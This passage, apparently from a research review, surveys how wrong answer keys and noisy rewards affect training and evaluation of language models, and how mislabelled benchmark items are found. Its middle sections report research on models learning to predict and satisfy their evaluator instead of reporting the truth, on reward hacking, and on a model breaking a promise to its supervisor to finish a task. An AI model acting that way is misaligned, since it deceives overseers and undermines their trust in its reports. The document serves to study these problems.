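The theory treats each question separately, but a policy is a single network, so what it learns on one question affects how it answers others. If it gets better at algebra on questions with correct keys, it will also correctly answer more algebra questions whose keys are wrong. Yang and colleagues observed this when half of the keys were wrong. Early in training, accuracy measured against the true answers rose almost equally on both kinds of question. Later, it kept rising on the questions with correct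 keys and lagged on the others.

They describe the balance with a simple model. Let ρ be the share of false keys, *H* the average help that a soundly keyed question gives to a wrongly keyed one, and *D* the average damage from a false key. Correct answers gain ground on the wrongly keyed questions as long as (1 − ρ)*H* is larger than ρ*D*, which means that ρ must be below

*H* / (*H* + *D*)

If a correct key helps half as much as a false key harms, the limit is one false key in three. The model assumes that the policy initially prefers the correct answer to the one in the false key, so it doesn't cover misconceptions that the policy already holds.

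### Evidence that wrong labels do little harm

The most surprising results come from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with extra mathematical training, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The first version of the paper reported the following gains.

| Source of the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
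| Correct labels | 29.1 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.1 |
| Random rewards | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards have a *J* of zero, so according to the theory the policy should have learned nothing from them. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the policy. They show that clipping can strengthen habits the model already has, even when the rewards contain no information. One such habit was writing code while reasoning, without running it, which this model did in 65 per cent of responses before training and in more than 90 per cent afterwards. The same rewards often produced no gain in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two models from other developers.

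*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested similar rewards, including one that rewarded only wrong answers, and supports a different explanation, which is that the model may have seen the test problems before. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Another proposed explanation is that strong models improve under almost any reward. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping.

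In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) deliberately reversed the rewards for a random share of questions, so that wrong responses earned the reward and correct ones earned nothing. They used an older method, PPO, which compares each response with a second network's estimate of the expected reward instead of with the group's average. With correct rewards, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 5 per cent on MATH-500 to a peak of 75.9 per cent. With rewards reversed for 40 per cent of questions, it still reached 72.0 per cent. When half were reversed, training failed because the rewards contained no information about which responses were correct.

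Most of the gain of about 70 points didn't depend on checking answers. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded stock phrases of step-by-step reasoning and ignored the final answer, and the model reached 70.2 per cent before it deteriorated. Checking answers correctly therefore added only about 5.6 points. Reversing 40 per cent of the rewards removed 3.8 of those points, which is a small part of the total gain but roughly two-thirds of the benefit of checking. These are peak scores, so chance may account for some of the difference.

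Reversed rewards also differ from a false key because they favour every wrong answer equally, not only one. The reported training covered 150 steps of 128 problems, drawn from a set of 57,000, so most problems came up at most once and the policy had little opportunity to learn any specific mistake. Zhu and Kang similarly object that random reversals don't resemble errors in an ordinary answer key, which produce the same wrong verdict each time.

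### Labels that were really wrong

Zhu and Kang also examined the "incorrect" labels that Shao and colleagues had used, which were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had failed to match the original key. Eight of the first 20 that Zhu and Kang sampled were correct. Sometimes the key listed only one of several right answers, and sometimes the checker had not recognised an equivalent expression. This undermined the experiment, because some of the labels that were meant to be wrong were right.

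To remove labels that were meant to be wrong but were actually correct, the researchers had GPT-5 Pro list every right answer to each problem. A program and a second model, GPT-5, then compared the labels with the lists. If GPT-5 Pro listed a false answer as right, the worst result was losing a usable problem. The researchers removed 16.4 per cent of the labels, which left 12,769 problems. In a final hand check of 100 cases, they found no mistakes in GPT-5's comparisons.

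They then trained the same model with GRPO on the remaining labels, all of which were wrong. Compared with training on correct labels, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems, AIME and AMC. Accuracy was no better than after training that rewarded only the answer's format. The trained model outperformed the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem, but it scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several, so the training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

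Shao and colleagues reported a 5-point gap on MATH-500 between training on correct and incorrect labels, compared with 9 points here. The correct labels hidden in the earlier data probably explain part of the apparent robustness, but not all of it, because a model's first-attempt accuracy can apparently improve even when all its training labels are wrong.

The damage grew with the share of wrong labels, from an average of 1.5 points when 10 per cent were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong. The model's responses also got shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME after training on wrong labels, compared with 1,343 after training on correct ones.

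Developers might not notice the problem during training, because the average reward was 149 per cent higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones. The wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, so it could reproduce them easily.

Zhu and Kang got a worse result with random whole numbers as labels, which left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. This seems odd, because a policy should seldom match a random number, and a key that it never matches is harmless. One possible explanation is that a lucky match gets a very large advantage and so reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. Yang and colleagues' inactive keys were strings that the model would hardly ever write, so lucky matches were much less likely.

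Zhu and Kang also tested five modified versions of GRPO with half of the labels wrong, including one designed to correct rewards for a known error rate. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels. Two of the methods discard any question on which all the responses got the same reward. That probably can't help against false keys, because it discards the harmless ones, which no response matched, and keeps those that reward a mistake.

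Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, seem to contradict this. They replaced keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer, which ought to be about the most harmful choice. With up to 30 per cent of keys replaced, most of their models scored close to those trained on correct keys. Qwen models trained on mathematics and science kept their gains with up to 70 per cent replaced.

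The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rahman and colleagues emphasise how much a model still improves over its starting point, while Zhu and Kang emphasise how far it falls short of a model trained on correct labels. Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points with 10 per cent of labels wrong, which could count as "close" on a graph. A model can also improve with half of its labels wrong and still improve less than it would have with correct ones, so both studies can be right.

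The effect of false keys also depends on the model. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Llama models began to degrade once half of the keys were false, and so did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which were probably rare in its original training. Llama's reward on the mathematics problems rose almost equally fast whatever the share of false keys, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Model family doesn't seem to determine the difference, since a small Llama model given further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning improved even with 70 per cent of its keys false.

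### Errors that people made

The researchers created the errors in all of these experiments. Zhu and Kang also studied real errors in BIRD, the set of database questions whose leaderboard changed so much when Jin and colleagues corrected the keys. They randomly sampled 600 items from its training set. One researcher proposed a correction where an item seemed wrong, and another checked it. They corrected 372 items, or 62 per cent.

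The researchers then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and on the corrected ones. To keep errors in the test from affecting the comparison, they used a version of BIRD's test questions that the company Arcwise had corrected. The models trained on the original items were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate. The GRPO variant that corrects for a known error rate gave no consistent improvement.

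This experiment is the best evidence of how ordinary annotation errors affect training, because people made the errors during normal work and the models are much larger than in the other experiments. However, it applies most directly to datasets with as many errors as BIRD. Each model also trained on the same 600 items ten times, including those with wrong keys. The performance loss would probably be smaller with a larger, cleaner dataset. If some corrections clarified the questions as well as fixing the keys, the clearer questions would account for part of the difference.

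### How the type of error explains the conflict

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that most of the apparent contradictions disappear once one separates the types of error. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes. Random reversals mostly slow the policy's learning because they give it nothing consistent to learn. Wrong labels that match the policy's existing mistakes reinforce those mistakes, and accuracy declines steadily as the share of such labels grows.

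The table groups the main results as Yang and colleagues do, by whether the policy can produce the false key.

| Type of error | *J* on an affected question | Usual effect on training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reversal of single verdicts | Lower, but positive if reversals are rare enough | Slower learning, sometimes lower final accuracy | Rad and colleagues |
| Random reversal of all the rewards for a question | −1 | Small loss in strong models, failure in some weaker ones | Lv and colleagues |
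| False key that the policy never matches | 0 | Wasted questions | Yang and colleagues |
| False key that the policy sometimes matches | Negative | Gradual loss of accuracy | Zhu and Kang |
| Checker error that the policy can learn to exploit | Can fall as the policy changes | Sometimes a plateau or collapse | Egashira and colleagues |

Errors that a policy can exploit are the most dangerous, because it can use the same exploit on many questions. Gupta and Joshi found that such errors may cause collapse even when they are rare at the start of training. Egashira and colleagues add that *J* predicts the outcome poorly then. Errors that the policy can't exploit often do much less harm. In one set of programming problems, tests that accepted some incorrect programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems.

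The effects of random errors vary more than the summary in Gupta and Joshi's review suggests. Lv and colleagues argue that reversing the rewards of single responses does little harm, and that only reversing them for whole questions is a real test. Plesner and colleagues, whose work the review includes, found the opposite in training on code. Reversing the rewards of whole groups at rates of up to 15 per cent lowered performance by less than 2 points, but reversing just 10 per cent of single rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. El Mansouri and colleagues, also in the review, found that random reversals lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without clipping, and restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

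The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Several important results also each come from a single run. Any result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 is suspect if the model had already seen the problems. Prior exposure is less likely to explain Zhu and Kang's losses, because they also appeared on sets that included competition problems published after the model's release.

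The mathematics experiments also don't test wrong reference answers that follow a common rule, like those in the depreciation problems. The wrong answers in the experiments were mostly unrelated mistakes, so a policy could match them only by repeating each one.

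## Learning the truth or learning what the evaluator will mark correct

When incorrect reference answers follow a common rule, a policy can learn that rule. Some researchers therefore argue that training on human judgements will produce models that give answers their evaluators will accept, even when those answers conflict with information the models have learned.

### The argument

An evaluator here is whatever decides the reward, such as an answer key, a rater or a reward model. The argument has four steps:

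1. Some of an evaluator's mistakes are predictable.
2. A capable model can learn to predict them.
3. A model that gives the answer the evaluator will accept then earns more reward than one that gives the true answer.
4. Training favours the behaviour that earns more reward.

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best theory of how people will score an answer therefore includes their errors, and a model that learns faithfully from human feedback learns those errors too.

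The size of the incentive depends on where the errors fall. Suppose the keys to 100 of 2,000 yes-or-no questions (5 per cent) are false, and two models can both answer every question correctly. The first always gives the true answer, while the second gives the answer that the key is more likely to contain for that kind of question.

| Where the 100 false keys fall | Reward for the truthful model | Reward for the evaluator-predicting model |
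|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Among 250 recognisable questions (40% of their keys are false) | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Among 125 recognisable questions (80% are false) | 1,900 | 1,975 |
| On 100 recognisable questions (all are false) | 1,900 | 2,000 |

If 5 per cent of the reference answers are wrong and a model can predict exactly which ones, it can earn the full reward by matching them, while a model that always answers truthfully loses 5 per cent. If the models can recognise only a kind of question on which 40 per cent of the reference answers are wrong, the true answer is still more likely to be marked correct, so both models give it. Errors can therefore be systematic without giving a model an incentive to answer falsely.

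A model also loses reward when it wrongly suspects a correct key. If it spots 80 of the 100 false keys but wrongly suspects 80 of the 1,900 correct ones, it receives no more reward than the truthful model.

Even a gap of 5 per cent matters more as training goes on, because once a model answers every question truthfully, it can earn more reward only by learning the answer key's mistakes.

### Human simulators and direct translators

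Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave a longer version of the argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the owners approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good.

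Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must have inferred that the tampering would happen. The owners therefore want to train another part of the system, the reporter, to report what the predictor has inferred, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

The owners can label only the situations they understand, so they train the reporter on those and hope that it will also answer honestly about the rest. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's picture of events into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that. Their answers agree whenever people can tell what happened. When the tampering is good enough to fool people, the direct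 translator reports the tampering, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

If people mislabel some situations in a predictable way, the human simulator copies their mistakes and fits the labels better, so training favors it. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside and assumed perfect labels, because they thought there were several promising ways to address label errors. They were more concerned that both reporters fit perfect labels equally well, so the labels can't determine which one training produces.

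Training could tolerate a few labelling errors if something else favoured the direct translator. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues estimate that if an honest reporter needs only 10,000 labelled situations, the error rate has to be well below one in 10,000. About 2 per cent of MMLU's reference answers are wrong, which is 200 times one in 10,000.

They suggest penalising only the answers people are confident are wrong, and having an AI critic point out how a label might be mistaken. They think that with enough care, an error rate as low as one in a billion may be achievable. The audits of existing benchmarks give some reason to doubt this, although few benchmark makers have discarded every question they were unsure about.

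### A theorem about feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) puts the argument into mathematical form. It represents training with a causal influence diagram, a graph showing how the parts of an environment affect one another, what an agent observes before it answers, and what determines its reward. An answer is honest if the agent considers it the most probable. The evaluator also observes only part of the environment, and it rewards the answer it considers most probable. An agent that always gives the evaluator's answer is an "evaluation simulator", a more general version of the human simulator.

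Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. In the table above, the 80 per cent case meets this condition and the 40 per cent case doesn't. If the mistakes are unpredictable noise, honesty may still earn the most reward.

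This result follows almost directly from the definitions. By definition, a robustly capable agent earns as much reward as possible in every variation of its environment, so it will agree with the evaluator if that earns the most reward. The proof shows exactly when the incentive to agree exists, but it is not evidence that real training produces agents this capable.

The impossibility theorem applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Suppose that an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. A model that judges whether the code is correct and a model that predicts the engineer's judgement receive the same reward. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is left out of the training set because the engineer couldn't label it reliably. If the training method doesn't favour one maximum-reward model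 over another, it may produce either. So no training strategy that depends only on the model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model.

Clean labels therefore remove the reward for copying the evaluator's mistakes, but they don't ensure that the model has learned to report the truth. How worrying this is depends on whether the assumption of indifference holds. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and real training methods find some solutions more easily than others. If they find honest models more easily, clean labels might be enough in practice.

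### Whether the evaluator is harder to learn

The truth may be easier to learn than what the evaluator will mark correct. A human simulator has to represent how people reason about everything relevant to the question, whereas a direct translator only has to find where the predictor represents each human concept. If so, developers could favour the direct translator by penalising complexity during training.

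Christiano and colleagues answer with a counterexample in which the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields. Translating this into the number of people in a room could take a very complicated function, while human reasoning stays as complicated as before. For a sufficiently large predictor, the human simulator would be simpler than that function.

They were more hopeful about penalising computing time, because a direct translator can reuse computations the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that this would work with a well-chosen set of hard questions.

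The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among events a person would consider possible. All of these counterexamples are worst cases, so they show that a method can fail but not how often it would.

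A model can learn to match the errors in an ordinary answer key without simulating a whole person. To match the false keys on depreciation, for example, it only has to learn one exception to the correct method. Language models also learn many common misconceptions from their training text, so they may need little extra training to predict that a rater holds one. Mistakes that differ from one rater to the next are much harder to predict, and a model gains less from learning them.

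### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much a capable model copies the mistakes of a less capable one. They trained a small language model on a task and used its answers as labels to fine-tune a larger model from the GPT-4 family. If the larger model merely imitated the small one, it would be no more accurate than the small one.

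Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. Suppose the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would be right 90 per cent of the time after training on correct labels. If the student reaches 75 per cent after training on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered half of the gap.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
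| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting people's preferences between chatbot responses | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The students copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

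Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. On the language benchmarks, this raised the median share recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the largest student with the smallest supervisor.

These results show that a capable model does not automatically learn every mistake in its labels, but the training was short. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained to fit the labels should learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly.

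The results were also worst on human preferences, the task most like training a reward model. The supervisors were small models, whose mistakes may be harder for a student to reproduce than common human misconceptions. In another experiment, students generalised less well when the supervisor's errors were easier to imitate.

Later theory supports this caution. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that most explanations of the effect rely on the student having some advantage over its supervisor, such as greater capacity, stronger limits on what it can fit, or early stopping. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that too much training makes the student overfit to the supervisor's labels. If early stopping protects the student, a long training run may remove that protection.

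*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact result for linear students, which can learn only weighted sums of a fixed set of features. Such a student inherits the part of a supervisor's error that its features can reproduce and may filter out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations. The student's error is 3 in the situation where it can't represent the largest part of the supervisors' error, and 6 in the other. Large language models are not linear students, but they can represent many patterns, including the rules behind common mistakes.

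### What reward reinforces

Another objection, raised by a participant in a LessWrong discussion of *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)*, is that rewards only strengthen whatever computations produced the rewarded responses. On this view, training doesn't search all possible models for the one with the highest reward, so flaws in the grading don't guarantee that the policy will come to exploit them.

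The experiments on false keys partly support this objection, since false keys that the policy never matched did little harm. But training can reward a policy that occasionally gives the same false answer as the key. The objection is also weaker for supervised training, where each false label directly raises the probability of the false answer, even if the model would not otherwise have given it.

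*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models come to aim for high scores from the grader, the automated process that evaluates their responses in training. This is hard to observe directly, because a model that tries to score well and one that tries to help the user behave identically whenever the same response achieves both goals.

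Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's code is influenced more by what graders reward or by what users prefer. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents stating, for example, that graders reward single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents stating the reverse. The difference between the two copies' code shows which has more influence.

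To check the method, researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied the method to four saved versions (checkpoints) from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, which makes it less likely that the trend arose only because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

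In an honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before the researchers trained it on any documents. The documents about task completion therefore changed little, but those about honesty made it keep the promise in most cases. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

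This is good evidence that one training run made a model more responsive to its grader, but it doesn't show that the grader's mistakes were the cause. The documents described what the grader would reward, so the model didn't have to discover any predictable errors itself. Højmark and colleagues also didn't compare the run with one whose graders made fewer mistakes. Friedl and colleagues' reasoning implies that a model could learn to follow even a perfect grader.

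Another of their experiments bears more directly on the argument because it used models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests by exploiting a grader's errors. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Rewarding a model for exploiting errors in one setting therefore seems to make it follow graders more in others, though the size of the effect differed greatly between the two models. Some of the increase may come from the additional training itself rather than from learning to cheat.

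### Looking inside the model

If a model's behaviour can't show whether it is being honest or predicting what its evaluator will mark correct, its internal activity might. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a network to predict a fact, such as whether a statement is true.

To test such methods, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers in certain contexts, then check whether a probe still finds the right ones. Friedl and colleagues recommend more experiments of this kind and cite *Eliciting latent knowledge from quirky language models* (Mallen et al., 2024). In these experiments, researchers know the true answers and choose when the model departs from them. Using the methods in practice is harder, because the model may have learned facts that its developers don't know, and its mistakes may follow a pattern that nobody chose.

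Some evidence from inside commercial models concerns how they represent the grader, not the truth. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

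Probes don't remove the need for correct labels, because researchers usually train them on labelled examples too. If the labels contain predictable mistakes, a probe that detects what the evaluator would accept will fit them better than one that detects the truth. If the labels are perfect but cover only questions that people can answer, the two probes will fit equally well.

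## Finding and repairing wrong reference answers

Checking every reference answer by hand is slow. Larson and Leach (2026) report in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that seven student volunteers spent about two years reviewing the 400,000 scanned pages of RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting documents into 16 types. Most auditors instead use models to flag suspect items and have people review only those.

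### Confident learning

Confident learning, the algorithm behind the study of ten test sets, flags an item when a classifier is confident that it belongs to a different class. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out the method, which has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it predict the rest, then rotate the parts until every item has a prediction. The classifier never trains on the label it is judging. Otherwise it could learn a wrong label and predict it confidently, and, as *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) points out, scores based on confidence would then miss the error.
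2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for wolves is the average probability of "wolf" that the classifier gives to images labelled as wolves.
3. Compare each item's probabilities with the thresholds. An image labelled "husky" that reaches the wolf threshold counts as a probable wolf. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts towards the most probable of those classes.
4. Count the items for each pair of given and probable labels, and scale the counts to the size of the dataset to estimate the number of errors. Flag that many items, starting with those whose given label is least probable compared with the best alternative.

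Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for huskies and 0.6 for wolves. If the classifier gives an image labelled "husky" a 0.65 probability of being a wolf, the algorithm counts the label as a probable error. At 0.55 it doesn't, even though the classifier still gives "wolf" the highest probability. Each class has its own threshold because a classifier may generally assign higher probabilities to some classes than to others.

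On ImageNet, experts found errors in 41 per cent of the flagged labels they sampled, about 2.6 times the rate for unflagged ones. But 89 per cent of the images were unflagged, and at those rates the unflagged images contained about three-quarters of the errors. Some flagged images were correctly labelled but unusual. Northcutt and colleagues give the example of a view of the runway from inside an aeroplane.

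Confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. It also needs most labels to be right, because the classifier learns from the labels under audit. It did badly on RVL-CDIP, where many errors follow a pattern. Larson and Leach's reviewers rejected or doubted 11.8 per cent of the test labels, but confident learning estimated an error rate of only 2.0 to 6.0 per cent. Of the pages labelled as letters, 30.7 per cent were mislabelled, and the algorithm found about one in eight of those errors. Most of the letters that the reviewers relabelled were memos, and a classifier trained on thousands of memos labelled "letter" learns to classify them as letters.

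Training and testing on different pages doesn't prevent this, because the same mistake recurs throughout the data. Some RVL-CDIP pages are placeholders that say the image is not available online, and most of them are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 placeholders in the test set as advertisements.

### Item response theory

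Item response theory needs no classifier, only a record of which models matched the key on which items. Land and Bikel used it in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (May 2026) to look for items on which stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones. In their four-parameter version, model *m* matches the key on item *i* with probability

*c*ᵢ + (*d*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) / (1 + e^(−*a*ᵢ(θₘ − *b*ᵢ)))

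Here θₘ is the model's ability, *b*ᵢ is the item's difficulty, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor *c*ᵢ is how often a very weak model matches the key, about 25 per cent if it guesses among four options. The ceiling *d*ᵢ is how often an arbitrarily strong model would match the key.

A sound question should have a ceiling near one. If the key is false, weak models may still match it by guessing, but strong models will choose the true answer and almost never match. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at one and once with it fixed at zero, and compared how well each version explained the responses:

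Δℓᵢ = ℓᵢ(*d*ᵢ = 0) − ℓᵢ(*d*ᵢ = 1)

where ℓᵢ is the average log-likelihood of the models' responses. A positive value means that the responses fit better if the strongest models never match the key. To keep suspicious items from distorting the abilities, they first estimated the abilities using only items on which generally better models did better.

They applied the test to 114 models and seven benchmarks, four of preference comparisons and three of factual multiple-choice questions. After they removed items with tied votes or identical answers from all the generative models, 19,164 items remained, and the test flagged 874 of them. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95 per cent were mislabelled, excluding items where either answer was acceptable. When items with two acceptable answers are also counted as faulty, 81 per cent of all the flagged items were faulty, compared with 3 per cent of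 the rest.

These figures rely on GPT-5.4, which judged each item after reading other models' arguments for and against the key, so they partly measure agreement among strong models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but that doesn't rule out mistakes that strong models share. A much simpler method, counting how often the ten best models missed the key, did nearly as well, at 91.5 per cent in the top 200. The full test also needs many models. With only seven, its precision in the top 100 fell from 98 to 71 per cent.

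Land and Bikel read the flagged items and found three sources of error. The most common was a mechanical rule for building the benchmark. RM-Bench, for example, pairs a good response with one containing a planted mistake, but in some pairs the good response is so short that the other is more useful. Other errors came from older datasets that benchmark makers had reused without rechecking. The remaining items had no single best answer. In one pair, a user asks how to beat his wife at checkers, and both responses refuse, treating the question as a threat against her.

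Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B was the reward model mentioned earlier that agreed with 78 per cent of the labels detected as wrong, against 38 per cent for its peers. Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The model's 40 million training pairs came from public datasets related to the benchmarks, so it may have learned some of the wrong labels by accident. Or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, by using them to choose between models or to shape the training data. The developers haven't released the training data, and the model's responses alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

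### Strong models, then experts

Auditors can also have several strong models answer each question and send an expert the questions where the models' answers contradict the key. Zhai and colleagues used roughly this method on Humanity's Last Exam, and Truong and colleagues gave experts a list of questions ranked by statistical signals.

The number of errors that experts find depends on how accurate the reference answers already are. *Physics* (2025), a university-level benchmark, screened its reference answers after a main audit. Two models both failed to match 301 of the answers, and on 168 of those they gave the same answer as each other. Reviewers independently worked out 157 of the 168 and proposed eight errors, of which a second reviewer confirmed six. The models' shared answer therefore exposed a wrong reference answer in only about 4 per cent of the reviewed cases. The second review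 was useful because it rejected a quarter of the proposed errors.

Reviewers should work out their own answer before they see the answer key or the models' answers. The workers in Ding and colleagues' study approved almost every link they were shown, and an expert who sees a plausible answer first may also accept it too readily.

### Errors that models share and hard items with correct keys

All three methods rely on models being right where the key is wrong. If the models share the misconception behind a wrong key, their answers match it and the item looks sound. The methods can also flag a correct key as wrong when strong models all make the same mistake.

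GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, probably contains examples of the second problem. Land and Bikel's test flagged 6 of the set's 165 questions, although two independent experts had answered each question correctly before it was included. On these 6 questions, weaker models answered almost at random, and stronger models chose the same plausible answer instead of the reference answer. The same pattern also occurs when the reference answer is wrong.

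Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often the label is wrong when there is such disagreement. People have relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch, so Guo could check the original labels on the images where classifiers disagreed with them. Judged by the new labels, 11.1 per cent of all the original labels are wrong. The last column of the table follows from the other two columns and this overall rate.

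| Images that a reviewer would check | Share of all images | Share of these with a wrong label | Share of all wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by one classifier (ResNet-50) | 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |

Flagging an image only when every classifier misses its label saves the reviewer a lot of work, but it overlooks four-fifths of the wrong labels and still flags many correct ones. Of the images that all 66 classifiers missed, 26 per cent had a correct label but showed several objects, and 11 per cent showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the classifiers recognised. An auditor who deleted every flagged image would also remove these difficult but correctly labelled ones.

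### Repairing only the misses

Auditors often check only the items that a model failed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong reference answers. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected 106 annotations in a test of questions about long documents. Zhang found these errors among questions that one system had answered confidently but incorrectly according to the reference answers, and he acknowledges that the error rate for the whole test remains unknown.

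Checking only the answers that were marked wrong is an efficient way to find errors in the reference answers, but it biases the model's repaired score upwards. The model gains a point when an auditor finds that its answer was true and the reference answer was false. It should also lose a point wherever it gave the same false answer as the reference answer, but those items were marked correct, so nobody checks them.

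Suppose a model matches the reference answer on 1,640 of 2,000 questions, scoring 82 per cent, but 120 of the reference answers are false. On those 120 questions, the model gives the true answer 80 times, the false reference answer 30 times and some other wrong answer 10 times. An auditor who checks only the 360 misses finds 90 false reference answers and awards 80 points, which raises the score to 86.0 per cent. Correcting all 120 would also remove the 30 points the model got for matching false reference answers, making the score 84.5 per cent.

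The repaired score is too high by the share of questions on which the model matches a false key, or *em* in the earlier notation. Here *e* is 6 per cent and *m* is 25 per cent, so the excess is 1.5 points. The bias is larger for a model that has learned the key's mistakes. It also favours the model whose misses the auditor checked, because other models gain only on questions that they missed too.

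Wrong answers can often match wrong reference answers. POPE tests whether models claim to see objects that aren't in a picture. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected POPE's wrong labels and removed ambiguous questions. On one version of the test, this almost doubled the number of false claims recorded for most models. Many pictures had apparently been labelled as containing an object that wasn't there, so models that wrongly reported it had been marked correct.

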